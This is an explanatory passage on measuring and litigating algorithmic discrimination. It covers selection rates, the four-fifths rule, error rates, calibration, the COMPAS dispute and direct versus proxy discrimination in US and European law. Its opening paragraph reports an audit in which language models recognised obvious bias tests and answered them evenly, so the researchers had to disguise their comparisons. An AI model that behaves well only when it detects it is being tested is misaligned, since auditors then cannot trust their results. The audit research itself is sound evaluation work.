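A result of "no bias" is especially easy to overinterpret. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, when models were asked the purpose of an obvious test, they labeled it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also always ranked applications equally when the applications differed only in race or only in a hobby, so these obvious tests revealed nothing about preference. The researchers had to hide the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Even then, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in the charitable aid study only for hiring, because their lending and triage tests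 were not sensitive enough.

An employer can get better evidence by auditing the whole system with its own prompts, advertisements and typical CVs. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats and planting a disparity of known size to check that the audit can detect it. They also advise checking that every group received the same applications. In one of their own tests, an apparent gap of 0.32 points against Black names shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

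## Types of unequal outcome and how they are measured

Most measures detect one of four kinds of inequality: unequal selection rates, unequal error rates, miscalibrated scores, or decisions that change when only the protected trait changes. A paired audit and a comparison of selection rates can give different results because they measure different kinds.

A hypothetical example shows how these differ. A lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 40 would, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 60% and 40%. The lender approves 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B.

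| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, would default | 15 | 10 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 15 | 10 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 25 | 50 |

Because of the selective labels problem, a real lender could fill in only the first two rows.

### Unequal selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the lender approves. The impact ratio compares the two rates:

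40% / 60% = 0.67.

Computer scientists call equal selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity. This measure is the easiest to calculate because it does not require repayment data, but it cannot show whether a lender chose borrowers well.

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for the ratio of selection rates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and three other American agencies put it in their guidelines on employee selection. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They can also count a smaller gap if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. They may discount a larger gap if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive attracted an unusual pool of candidates.

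The lender's ratio of 0.67 falls below the threshold, but the guidelines cover employment, not lending. Even in employment cases, the rule does not bind courts. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the Supreme Court has called it only a rule of thumb. Courts have rejected claims with ratios below 0.8 and accepted others with ratios above it. The guidelines may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, considers their reading of Title VII unconstitutional, and according to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind parts of them.

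The ratio of selection rates also depends on how selective the decision is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, although the gap is half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although the gap is 17 points. The second employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected.

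An employer can also pick a cut-off that equalises selection rates while the ranking above it favours one group. Suppose 50 people from each group pass a first screening, but the top 30 are all from group A. If managers interview from the top of the list, they may not interview anyone from group B.

A variant called conditional statistical parity compares only people who share a legitimate feature. Suppose the lender approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. If group A has 60 high earners and 40 low earners, while group B has 20 and 80, the lender approves 48 + 12 = 60 people from group A and 16 + 24 = 40 from group B. The overall approval rates differ, but there is no gap within either income band. As with "explainable" discrimination, this does not by itself justify relying on income.

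### Statistical significance

Even a lender that treats both groups alike will approve slightly different shares of each by chance. Analysts therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. For two selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, a common test uses

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*m*(1 − *m*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *m* is the approval rate for both groups together. By convention, a gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance would produce about one time in twenty. For the lender, *m* is 50%, so *z* = 0.20/√(0.25 × 0.02) = 2.83. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times.

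If the lender had only ten applicants in each group and approved six in one and four in the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would be 0.89. One different decision in each group would make the rates equal.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. If a lender tossed a coin to decide whether to approve each applicant in two groups of ten, there would be a 56% chance that one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the other's. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule often makes large errors, both by signalling disparities that do not exist and by missing real ones.

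In large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a lender approved 50% of 10,000 applicants in one group and 48% of 10,000 in another, the difference would have a *z* of 2.83, but the impact ratio would be 0.96. Raghavan and Kim report that courts consider both the size of a gap and its significance, without a fixed rule for combining them.

### Pooled ratios and single positions

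Suppose the lender also offers car loans, and approves 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. Across both products it approves half of each group, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. The ratio for each product is 0.67, with group A at a disadvantage in car loans and group B in the other product.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in real hiring data. They analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its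 database. The model then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Black applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.90 (52.5/58.3). Bommasani and colleagues then separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

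By this standard, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. This left 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the corrected figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have advanced.

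The federal guidelines support this approach because they refer to the selection process "for a job". New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its official example appears to merge data from several employers. An auditor who followed that example could miss the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found.

Only about 40% of applicants in the study stated their race, and the researchers had no measure of job performance. They could not tell whether the games predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law.

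They also found an inequality that comparing group ratios would not reveal. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. These people were probably suitable for some jobs. When the researchers obtained decisions from 495 models for 939 applicants, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against someone in repeated applications.

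### Error-rate disparity

Selection rates ignore who would have repaid, whereas error rates compare the lender's decisions with the actual outcomes:

- wrongful refusal rate = good payers refused / all good payers
- wrongful approval rate = non-payers approved / all non-payers

The lender refuses 15 of 60 good payers in group A and 10 of 40 in group B, which is 25% of each. It approves 15 of 40 non-payers in group A (37.5%) and 10 of 60 in group B (16.7%). In computer science, equalised odds means that both error rates are the same across groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires equal error rates only among people who deserve the favourable decision, who are the good payers in this example. The lender meets equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because it approves non-payers at different rates.

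Which error matters more depends on the decision. In lending, a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the lender, though it can also leave the borrower in debt. In criminal justice, a wrong high-risk label hurts a defendant who would not have reoffended.

### Miscalibration

A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes this as

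P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group B) for every score *s*,

where *Y* = 1 means that the outcome occurs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the rate to match the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay in each group.

Suppose the lender's model gives every approved applicant a 75% chance of repaying and every refused applicant a 25% chance. Both figures are correct for the two groups combined. The 75% figure is also correct within each group, since 45 of 60 approved applicants in group A and 30 of 40 in group B repay. This share is the model's precision, and equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. But among refused applicants, 37.5% of group A and 16.7% of group B would have repaid. The model underestimates the chance of repayment for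 refused applicants in group A and overestimates it for those in group B, so it is miscalibrated within each group despite having predictive parity.

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a related measure for British law, conditional estimation parity. It requires the average estimation error to be the same across groups, among people with the same legitimate features. For the refused applicants, the average error is −12.5 percentage points in group A and +8.3 in group B. They want to separate gaps caused by a model's errors from gaps that reflect a true difference in risk. This distinction is useful, but a real lender can only estimate these errors.

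Calibration also depends on the label: the American hospital system's scores were roughly calibrated for costs but not for illness.

### Decisions that change with the trait alone

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, describes a "twin test". Two people who are identical except for their sex should receive the same prediction. As a formula,

E(*ŷ* | *X*, *S*) = E(*ŷ* | *X*),

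where *X* is the unprotected information, *S* is the protected trait and *ŷ* is the model's output. Once *X* is fixed, the trait should make no difference.

A paired audit applies this test to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the lender reruns all 200 applications with the group switched, and eight decisions change. The flip rate is 8/200, or 4%. If seven of these applicants do better as members of group A and one does better as a member of group B, the net advantage of group A is (7 − 1)/200, or 3 percentage points.

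If the model never receives the trait, the lender passes this test automatically, even with an impact ratio of 0.67. Žliobaitė therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. Conversely, the usual measures can miss a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study.

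Changing only a person's recorded sex can miss part of the influence of sex, which may also have affected other entries, such as career breaks. Causal measures try to change those entries as well. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes them as the most reliable measures for disparate treatment. However, their reliability depends on assumptions about what causes what, which the parties to a lawsuit are likely to dispute.

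### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The lender's precision is the same in each group, and it approves the same share of good payers in each. Because the groups' base rates differ, its wrongful approval rates must differ too.

Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of good payers whom the lender approves, and *v* its precision. Out of *n* applicants, the lender approves *npt* good payers. For each of them it also approves (1 − *v*)/*v* non-payers. Dividing the total by the *n*(1 − *p*) non-payers in the group gives Chouldechova's formula:

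wrongful approval rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

With *v* and *t* both at 75%, this is 1.5 × ⅓ × 0.75 = 37.5% for group A and ⅔ × ⅓ × 0.75 = 16.7% for group B. When *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, the results are equal only if the base rates are equal, the lender makes no wrongful approvals, or it approves nobody who would repay.

A group's selection rate is *pt*/*v*, so when *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of their base rates, 40/60.

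Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score *x* for good payers in both groups, and the same average score *y* for non-payers in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or (1 − *x*)*p* = (1 − *p*)*y*. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction. They also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

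Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. If *f* is the wrongful approval rate, a group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). If base rates differ, selection rates can then be equal only if the lender approves good payers and non-payers equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work has established that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

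The table shows what the lender might gain and lose by equalising different measures. Each cell gives group A first.

| What the lender equalises | Approved | Impact ratio | Precision | Good payers approved | Non-payers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and good payers approved (original) | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% | 37.5%, 16.7% |
| Calibration at both scores | 70%, 30% | 0.43 | 75%, 75% | 87.5%, 56.3% | 43.8%, 12.5% |
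| Both error rates | 55%, 45% | 0.82 | 81.8%, 66.7% | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% |
| Selection rates | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 80%, 64% | 66.7%, 80% | 25%, 30% |

Correcting the miscalibration among refused applicants would lower the impact ratio, because more of group A would qualify for the higher score. Equalizing error rates would bring the ratio above 0.8, but approved applicants from group B would then be less likely to repay than those from group A.

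### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people as low risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

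Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that Black and white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica and its critics were both right about the measures they had chosen.

Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 of the defendants, which recorded that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. By her formula, if COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had identified the same share of reoffenders in each, the rate of wrongful high-risk labels would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk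 too low, but a substantial gap remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

Chouldechova also shows how such a gap affects punishment. Suppose that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the tool labels 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants high-risk, and courts give people with that label an extra 12 months in prison. The Black defendants would then serve an average of 12 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 2.4 months longer than the white defendants.

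Some gap is mathematically unavoidable, but that does not justify all of it, because the COMPAS audit described earlier found similarly accurate models with smaller racial disparities.

Critics of fairness constraints argue that equalising outcomes makes predictions less accurate, leading courts to release more people who later commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the size of this effect in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. The COMPAS formula is secret, so they trained a standard model on ProPublica's data. They then constrained the model to label roughly equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants high-risk.

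The constrained model wrongly labelled 2 Black defendants high risk, down from 63. But 250 Black defendants it rated low risk were later rearrested, up from 107. The model seems to have achieved equality mostly by labelling very few people high risk.

A critic would count the additional 143 people as a drawback of fairness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a poor measure of crime, because police arrest Black people more readily. They cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. Rearrests also include minor offences, whereas parole and bail decisions are supposed to depend mainly on the risk of violent crime.

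This is a strong objection to treating every rearrest as a harm to public safety. It does not show that there is no harm, because no dataset records everyone who reoffended. The base rates of 51% and 39% are uncertain for the same reason, so it is also uncertain how much of the gap in COMPAS they can explain.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tried to isolate the effect of race by comparing defendants with similar records. They estimate that Black defendants received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar defendants. This comparison resembles a twin test, but it isolates the effect of race only if the data include every relevant difference between the defendants.

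Their comparison with the four-fifths rule is less convincing. They report a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.48 in the original data and 0.38 in their model's predictions, and note that both are far below 0.8. The disparity did grow, since Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to receive the high-risk label in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. But the four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, and the high-risk label is unfavourable. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.81, but the same calculation for rejections gives 10/27, or 0.37.

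### Which legal claims the measures can support

| Measure | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, with a significance test | Disparate impact or indirect discrimination | Whether the practice is justified |
| Error rates | Disparate impact or indirect discrimination, especially if one group's qualified applicants face more refusals | Whether the labels are accurate |
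| Calibration | Mainly disparate impact or indirect discrimination, as evidence for or against a justification | Whether the target variable is legitimate |
| Flip rate | Disparate treatment or direct discrimination | Intent in American law, and the role of proxies |

None of these measures is a legal test by itself. In an American disparate impact case, even a large and statistically significant gap in selection rates is only the first step in the argument. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that British courts set no fixed statistical threshold and do not always rely on statistics.

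The two sides can choose different measures from the same data. A claimant from group B could point to the lender's impact ratio of 0.67. The lender could answer that, in each group, it approves 75% of good payers and 75% of approved borrowers repay. A court would have to decide whether predicting repayment in this way justifies the gap in approval rates, and whether another model would serve the lender as well with a smaller gap.

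Raghavan and Kim worry about developers aiming for a particular measure in advance. Some vendors of hiring tools test a model for gaps in selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. This may reduce discrimination, but it can make it very hard for a rejected applicant to bring a disparate impact claim, even if the model is still less accurate for that applicant's group.

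## Disparate treatment and direct discrimination

Claims of disparate treatment and direct discrimination depend on why an employer rejected a particular applicant, and a gap in selection rates does not show that reason. A claimant can win without group statistics, and even a very large gap does not guarantee success.

### The two definitions

Title VII forbids American employers to treat someone worse "because of" a protected trait. In practice, a claimant must show either that the employer openly classified people by the trait or that it meant to discriminate. The EU's 2006 directive on sex equality at work defines direct discrimination as treating a person worse on grounds of sex than someone else in a similar position "is, has been or would be" treated. Because of the words "would be", a woman can compare herself with a hypothetical man if no man applied for the job.

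Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, sets the two categories side by side. The table adapts her comparison.

| | Disparate treatment (US) | Direct discrimination (EU and UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between trait and treatment | Intent, or open classification by the trait | The trait was a ground of the treatment |
| Benign motive | No defence to open classification | No defence |
| Unconscious bias | Disputed | Covered |
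| Usual defence in employment | The trait is a genuine qualification for the job | The trait is a genuine requirement of the job |

The defences to disparate treatment and direct discrimination are narrow. A theatre can require a woman for a female role, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that an employer cannot justify discrimination by citing customers' preferences. The main exception in Europe is age discrimination, which employers can sometimes justify even when it is direct.

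The trait does not have to be the only reason for the treatment, or even the main one. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* puts the threshold at a significant influence on the outcome. Under Title VII, a claimant can similarly succeed by showing that the trait was a motivating factor. But the trait must be more than part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman, and lost, because the tribunal found that the breakdown was the reason for her dismissal.

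The rules of proof also favour European claimants. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that the protected trait played no part. An American employer usually only has to state a lawful reason, and the claimant must then persuade the court that this reason is a pretext. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a British employer that uses an opaque model may find it almost impossible to meet its burden of proof.

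A claimant still needs some initial facts, and Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, argues that the opacity of machine learning often prevents claimants from getting them. The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may help. The case concerned a woman whom a telephone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, and the court held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their personal data.

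### JFS and the two routes to direct discrimination

JFS, a Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. The school refused to admit a boy whose mother had converted under non-Orthodox rabbis. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was direct race discrimination, because the school's test depended on descent through the mother. The majority accepted that the school had acted for religious reasons and without racism.

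Kelly-Lyth quotes the majority's description of two forms of direct discrimination. A decision-maker may act on a ground that is, "however worthy or benign the motive, inherently racial", or for a reason that is "subjectively racial".

A criterion is inherently discriminatory if it is inseparable from the trait, whatever the person applying it has in mind. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a council let people who had reached the state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay and a woman of 62 did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but it had discriminated directly against men. (How closely a criterion must match the trait is the central difficulty with proxies.)

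A reason is subjectively discriminatory if a protected trait influenced the decision-maker, consciously or not. The stated criterion can still be neutral. For example, a manager who marks women's applications more harshly discriminates in this way even if she believes she is judging experience.

### A model with sex as an input

A pension fund model that takes sex as an input and charges women more because they live longer would repeat the practice challenged in *Manhart*. In that case, the US Supreme Court asked whether each woman would have been charged differently but for her sex, and refused to read a cost defence into Title VII.

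The Court still allowed an employer to pay equal sums into every worker's pension and let each retiree buy whatever income the money would buy on the open market. An insurer there might still pay women less per month, because Title VII binds employers, not insurers in general. *Test-Achats* closed this gap in the EU by requiring insurers themselves to treat men and women equally, even though sex helps predict claims. The EU court reasoned fairly narrowly that an exception without a time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal premiums for men and women.

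Credit scoring provides a more recent example. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had directly discriminated against a man on several grounds when it refused him credit for online purchases. The lender's score gave men fewer points than women and native Finnish speakers fewer than native Swedish speakers. It also used his age and where he lived, but nobody had assessed his own finances.

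In each of these cases, using the trait left someone worse off. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that British law does not generally forbid a decision-maker to know or consider a protected characteristic. A model might therefore lawfully include sex if doing so makes its predictions more accurate and treats nobody less favourably. They advise caution because British lenders and employers have no official guidance on this.

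### Masking

An employer that wants to hire few women can do so without giving a model the applicants' sex. It could train twenty equally accurate models on neutral inputs and pick the one that recommends the fewest women.

A model that does not use a protected trait can still disadvantage a group, and American law covers this most clearly when the employer intended the result. Redlining worked this way before computers, using neighbourhood as a proxy for race. In Europe, the employer's aim would be a subjectively discriminatory reason, and evidence of it would settle the case.

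Disparate treatment is hard to prove in such a case because the evidence lies in how the employer chose the model, not in the model itself. A claimant would look for emails, the nineteen rejected models, and a record of how the employer compared them. American courts accept such circumstantial evidence, but showing that the employer knew the model would recommend few women is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that the state must have acted "because of" the harm to women and not merely "in spite of" it. An employer who kept the model because it was cheap, and regretted the effect, would probably not be liable for disparate treatment.

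### Advertising tools that exclude groups

An employer that uses a tool like Facebook's "ethnic affinity" option to hide a vacancy from women is sorting people by sex and denying one group an opportunity. This is clearly disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe, even if the employer has a good commercial reason.

The harder problems are finding a claimant and deciding who else is liable. A woman who never sees an advertisement will not know to complain. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who publicly said he would not recruit immigrants had discriminated directly, although nobody had identified a rejected applicant. In *Algorithms, artificial intelligence and discrimination*, a study of Norwegian law, Strand (2025) expects that organisations will sometimes have to bring cases because no individual does. She would direct most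 claims at the decision-maker, here the advertiser. Norway also forbids instructing others to discriminate or taking part in their discrimination. She thinks these rules, which are still undeveloped, might apply to a developer.

The case is less clear if the advertiser excludes nobody but the platform's own model shows the job advertisement mostly to men. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements relied partly on protected traits. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether this was disparate treatment.

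### A model that learned managers' prejudice

An employer who innocently trains a hiring model on managers' prejudiced scores would probably not be liable for disparate treatment in an American court. Most European scholars have likewise treated the use of such models as indirect discrimination.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth call this focus "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed". They do not claim that every biased model discriminates directly. Their argument about learned prejudice, which Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, restates, runs roughly as follows:

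1. Treating a woman less favourably on grounds of her sex is direct discrimination, whatever the motive.
2. Sex can be the ground without the decision-maker's knowledge, so a manager's unconscious bias counts.
3. When managers have favoured men, a model that learns from their decisions can come to prefer traits that are common among men. It then reproduces the managers' bias.
4. An employer is no less responsible for bias that a program applies than for bias that a person applies.
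5. An employer who rejects a woman because of such a model has therefore discriminated against her directly.

The first premise is settled law. The second is settled in Britain, where the House of Lords accepted it in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport*, but Kelly-Lyth notes that the EU's Court of Justice has been less explicit. She bases the fourth on the EU directives' wording that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination", which doesn't specify who must discriminate.

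Most of the doubt concerns the third premise, partly because prejudice is hard to tell from merit. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that links slow speech and active verbs to higher sales. If people who speak this way sell more because clients prefer men, and men tend to speak this way, the model is in effect predicting sex. If slow speech helps to explain a product, the model has found a useful skill. The data would show the same correlation in either case.

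The comparison with a man is another problem. Suppose the managers used to mark down applicants who played netball, most of whom were women. The model gives a woman who played netball 57 points, below the pass mark of 60. It would have given her 63 if the managers had been fair, so she missed the interview because of their bias. But a man who listed netball would also have scored 57, so the employer can say that it treated her as it would have treated a man with the same CV. She could answer that the right comparison is with a man of the same ability, who would usually have scored higher. Her argument can succeed only if a court accepts this comparison.

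Adams-Prassl and his co-authors also consider models that work badly for a group because the data contain too few of its members. Kelly-Lyth thinks it "artificial to deny" that a Black woman is disadvantaged on grounds of race and sex when a face recognition system fails to identify her, but she accepts that courts' existing interpretations do not seem to cover this. This is a weaker case of direct discrimination than learned prejudice, because the model has not copied a biased decision.

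A follow-up paper by the same three scholars, *Legal Taxonomies of Machine Bias* (2023), turns to computer science. If some learned bias is direct discrimination, comparing outcomes between groups is not enough, and developers also need ways to find out why a model gave someone a low score.

### Whether a model can have a reason

One objection is that direct discrimination concerns reasons, and a model has none. The account in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) provides a basis for this objection. It holds that someone discriminates directly by treating a person adversely and regarding that person's protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. A program that adds up weighted inputs doesn't regard anything as a reason to act, and an employer who doesn't know about the bias doesn't regard the trait as a reason to treat the person adversely.

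Kelly-Lyth responds with the example of an employer's paper scoring form on which staff must deduct five points from anyone who attended a girls' school. The employer is liable whatever the person filling in the form believes, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason why the result should differ when software makes the deduction. She adds that the true reasons for human decisions are hard to discover, whereas an investigator can often trace what produced a model's score and can examine its training data.

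Both the example and *James v Eastleigh*, a case that fits badly with Campbell and Smith's account, show that direct discrimination does not always require a biased mind. But attendance at a girls' school is an inherently discriminatory criterion, and nothing on the netball player's CV is tied to her sex in that way. She therefore needs the subjective route, which courts have developed by asking what someone was thinking. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which the same three scholars wrote with Weerts in 2024, concedes that the case law contains no clear test of subjective discrimination that could be applied to machines, so it deals only with inherently discriminatory criteria.

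She could avoid the difficulty by focusing on the managers rather than the model, since they had discriminatory reasons for their scores and the employer adopted those scores. The court would then have to decide how far back in the chain of decisions a discriminatory reason can lie, which Mishcon de Reya considers unclear.

### The missing justification

Critics can also object that the argument would deny employers a defence they ought to have. Suppose managers used to recommend 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. The employer replaces them with a model trained on their scores, which recommends 50 men and 40 women. If the remaining gap is classed as indirect discrimination, the employer can point to the improvement, and Kelly-Lyth thinks a court would most likely accept such a tool as proportionate if it was the least biased one available. If the gap is direct discrimination,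 the improvement is no defence, and the employer may decide that keeping the managers would have been safer.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth accept this consequence. A notice from the UT Austin School of Information about a talk by Binns lists "the absence of proportionate justifications" among the ramifications of their view. Their position is consistent, because the managers' unconscious bias was itself direct discrimination, which the employer could not have justified either. The ten women who still miss out do so for the same reason as the twenty before them. Kelly-Lyth also worries that employers can justify a model too easily. An employer may call a model accurate because the people it favours later win promotion, even though the managers who promote them share the old bias.

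This reply is stronger in principle than in practice. A model's bias leaves more evidence than a manager's because the model produces a score for every applicant. An employer who halves bias by automating decisions could therefore face more successful claims than one who does nothing. Strand suggests that Norway consider a separate rule on when differential treatment by an algorithm is lawful, partly because direct and indirect discrimination are hard to distinguish in such systems. Kelly-Lyth prefers to keep the existing categories and let courts work out the hard cases.

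### Deleting the protected trait

Technical papers often define direct discrimination by a model's inputs. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), a system that gives no weight to gender does not discriminate directly by gender. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* traces this view to American law, where most scholars have assumed that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving out protected traits, unless someone chose the other inputs to harm a group. Sargeant and Magnusson think it is a mistake to apply this assumption in Britain.

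Deleting sex from the formula does work for the pension model. A man and a woman with the same record then pay the same, provided no other entry, such as "husband" or "wife", reveals their sex.

Removing sex from a model's inputs does not prevent masking, since an employer can leave sex out and still pick the model that recommends the fewest women. It also does not correct the managers' prejudice, which is in the labels. Developers could also delete every input that hints at sex, but as with Amazon's recruiting tool, they could not be sure of finding them all. In advertising, the buyer instructs the platform to exclude people by sex. The platform can remove that option, but taking sex out of its own prediction model would not stop advertisers from using the option.

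Deleting data on sex also makes it harder for an employer to discover that its model penalizes women, or to correct the problem.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether bias that a model learned from people is direct discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* is well known among European specialists, but about a year after it appeared, the law firm Mishcon de Reya knew of no court that had considered whether a set of factors combined by an algorithm could amount to direct discrimination.

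*Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, reviews the main European rulings on automated decisions up to December 2025. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice barred the use of self-learning systems to screen air passengers, partly to prevent discriminatory results. In 2023, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. These cases and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned privacy and data protection, and none defined the limits of direct discrimination.

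National rulings on discrimination have involved simpler systems. The Finnish tribunal could find direct discrimination because Svea Ekonomi's score used sex, language and age openly. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose ranking of riders penalised late cancellations even when the rider had been on strike. The court treated this as indirect discrimination because the same rule applied to everyone.

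## Proxy discrimination

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs often changes little, because other inputs can act as proxies for the missing trait. Lawyers and computer scientists call this "proxy discrimination", but they use the term for several things.

### Three meanings of the term

In its oldest sense, proxy discrimination means deliberately using a neutral criterion to single out a protected group, as banks and insurers did when they used redlining to avoid African American customers.

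Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as any neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason, whether or not the firm has a discriminatory motive. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA tests, which detect genetic variants linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans. But membership would predict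 claims just as well if the insurer knew applicants' race, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination by race.

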